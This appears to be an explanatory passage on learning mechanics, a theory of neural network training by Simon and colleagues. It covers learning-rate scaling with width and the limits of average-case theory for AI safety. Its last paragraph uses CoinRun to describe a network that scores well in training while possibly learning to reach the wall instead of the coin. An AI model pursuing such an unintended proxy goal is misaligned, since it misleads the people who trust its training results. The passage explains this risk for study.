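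One example from Simon and colleagues concerns the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Under the standard method, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider. Theorists worked out another way to scale the network and its training that keeps the best rate nearly constant. Developers can therefore find a good rate on a small network and use it on a large one. Theory guides this extrapolation, although Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory describes the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

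Simon and colleagues include rigorous foundations for AI safety among the aims of learning mechanics, but most current work predicts averages over a whole network or dataset. Such a prediction can be accurate even if the network gives a disastrous answer to one question in a million. The researchers also expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to explain what a network's computations mean, and hope to combine it with research that identifies which parts of a network are responsible for particular behaviour.

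A theory of learning would also have to distinguish the intended solution from one that merely works in training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that existing theory does not guarantee that training selects the intended one. Theorists might one day predict how quickly a network learns the CoinRun game and how well it scores in the training levels, and still not know whether it is learning to reach the coin or the wall.
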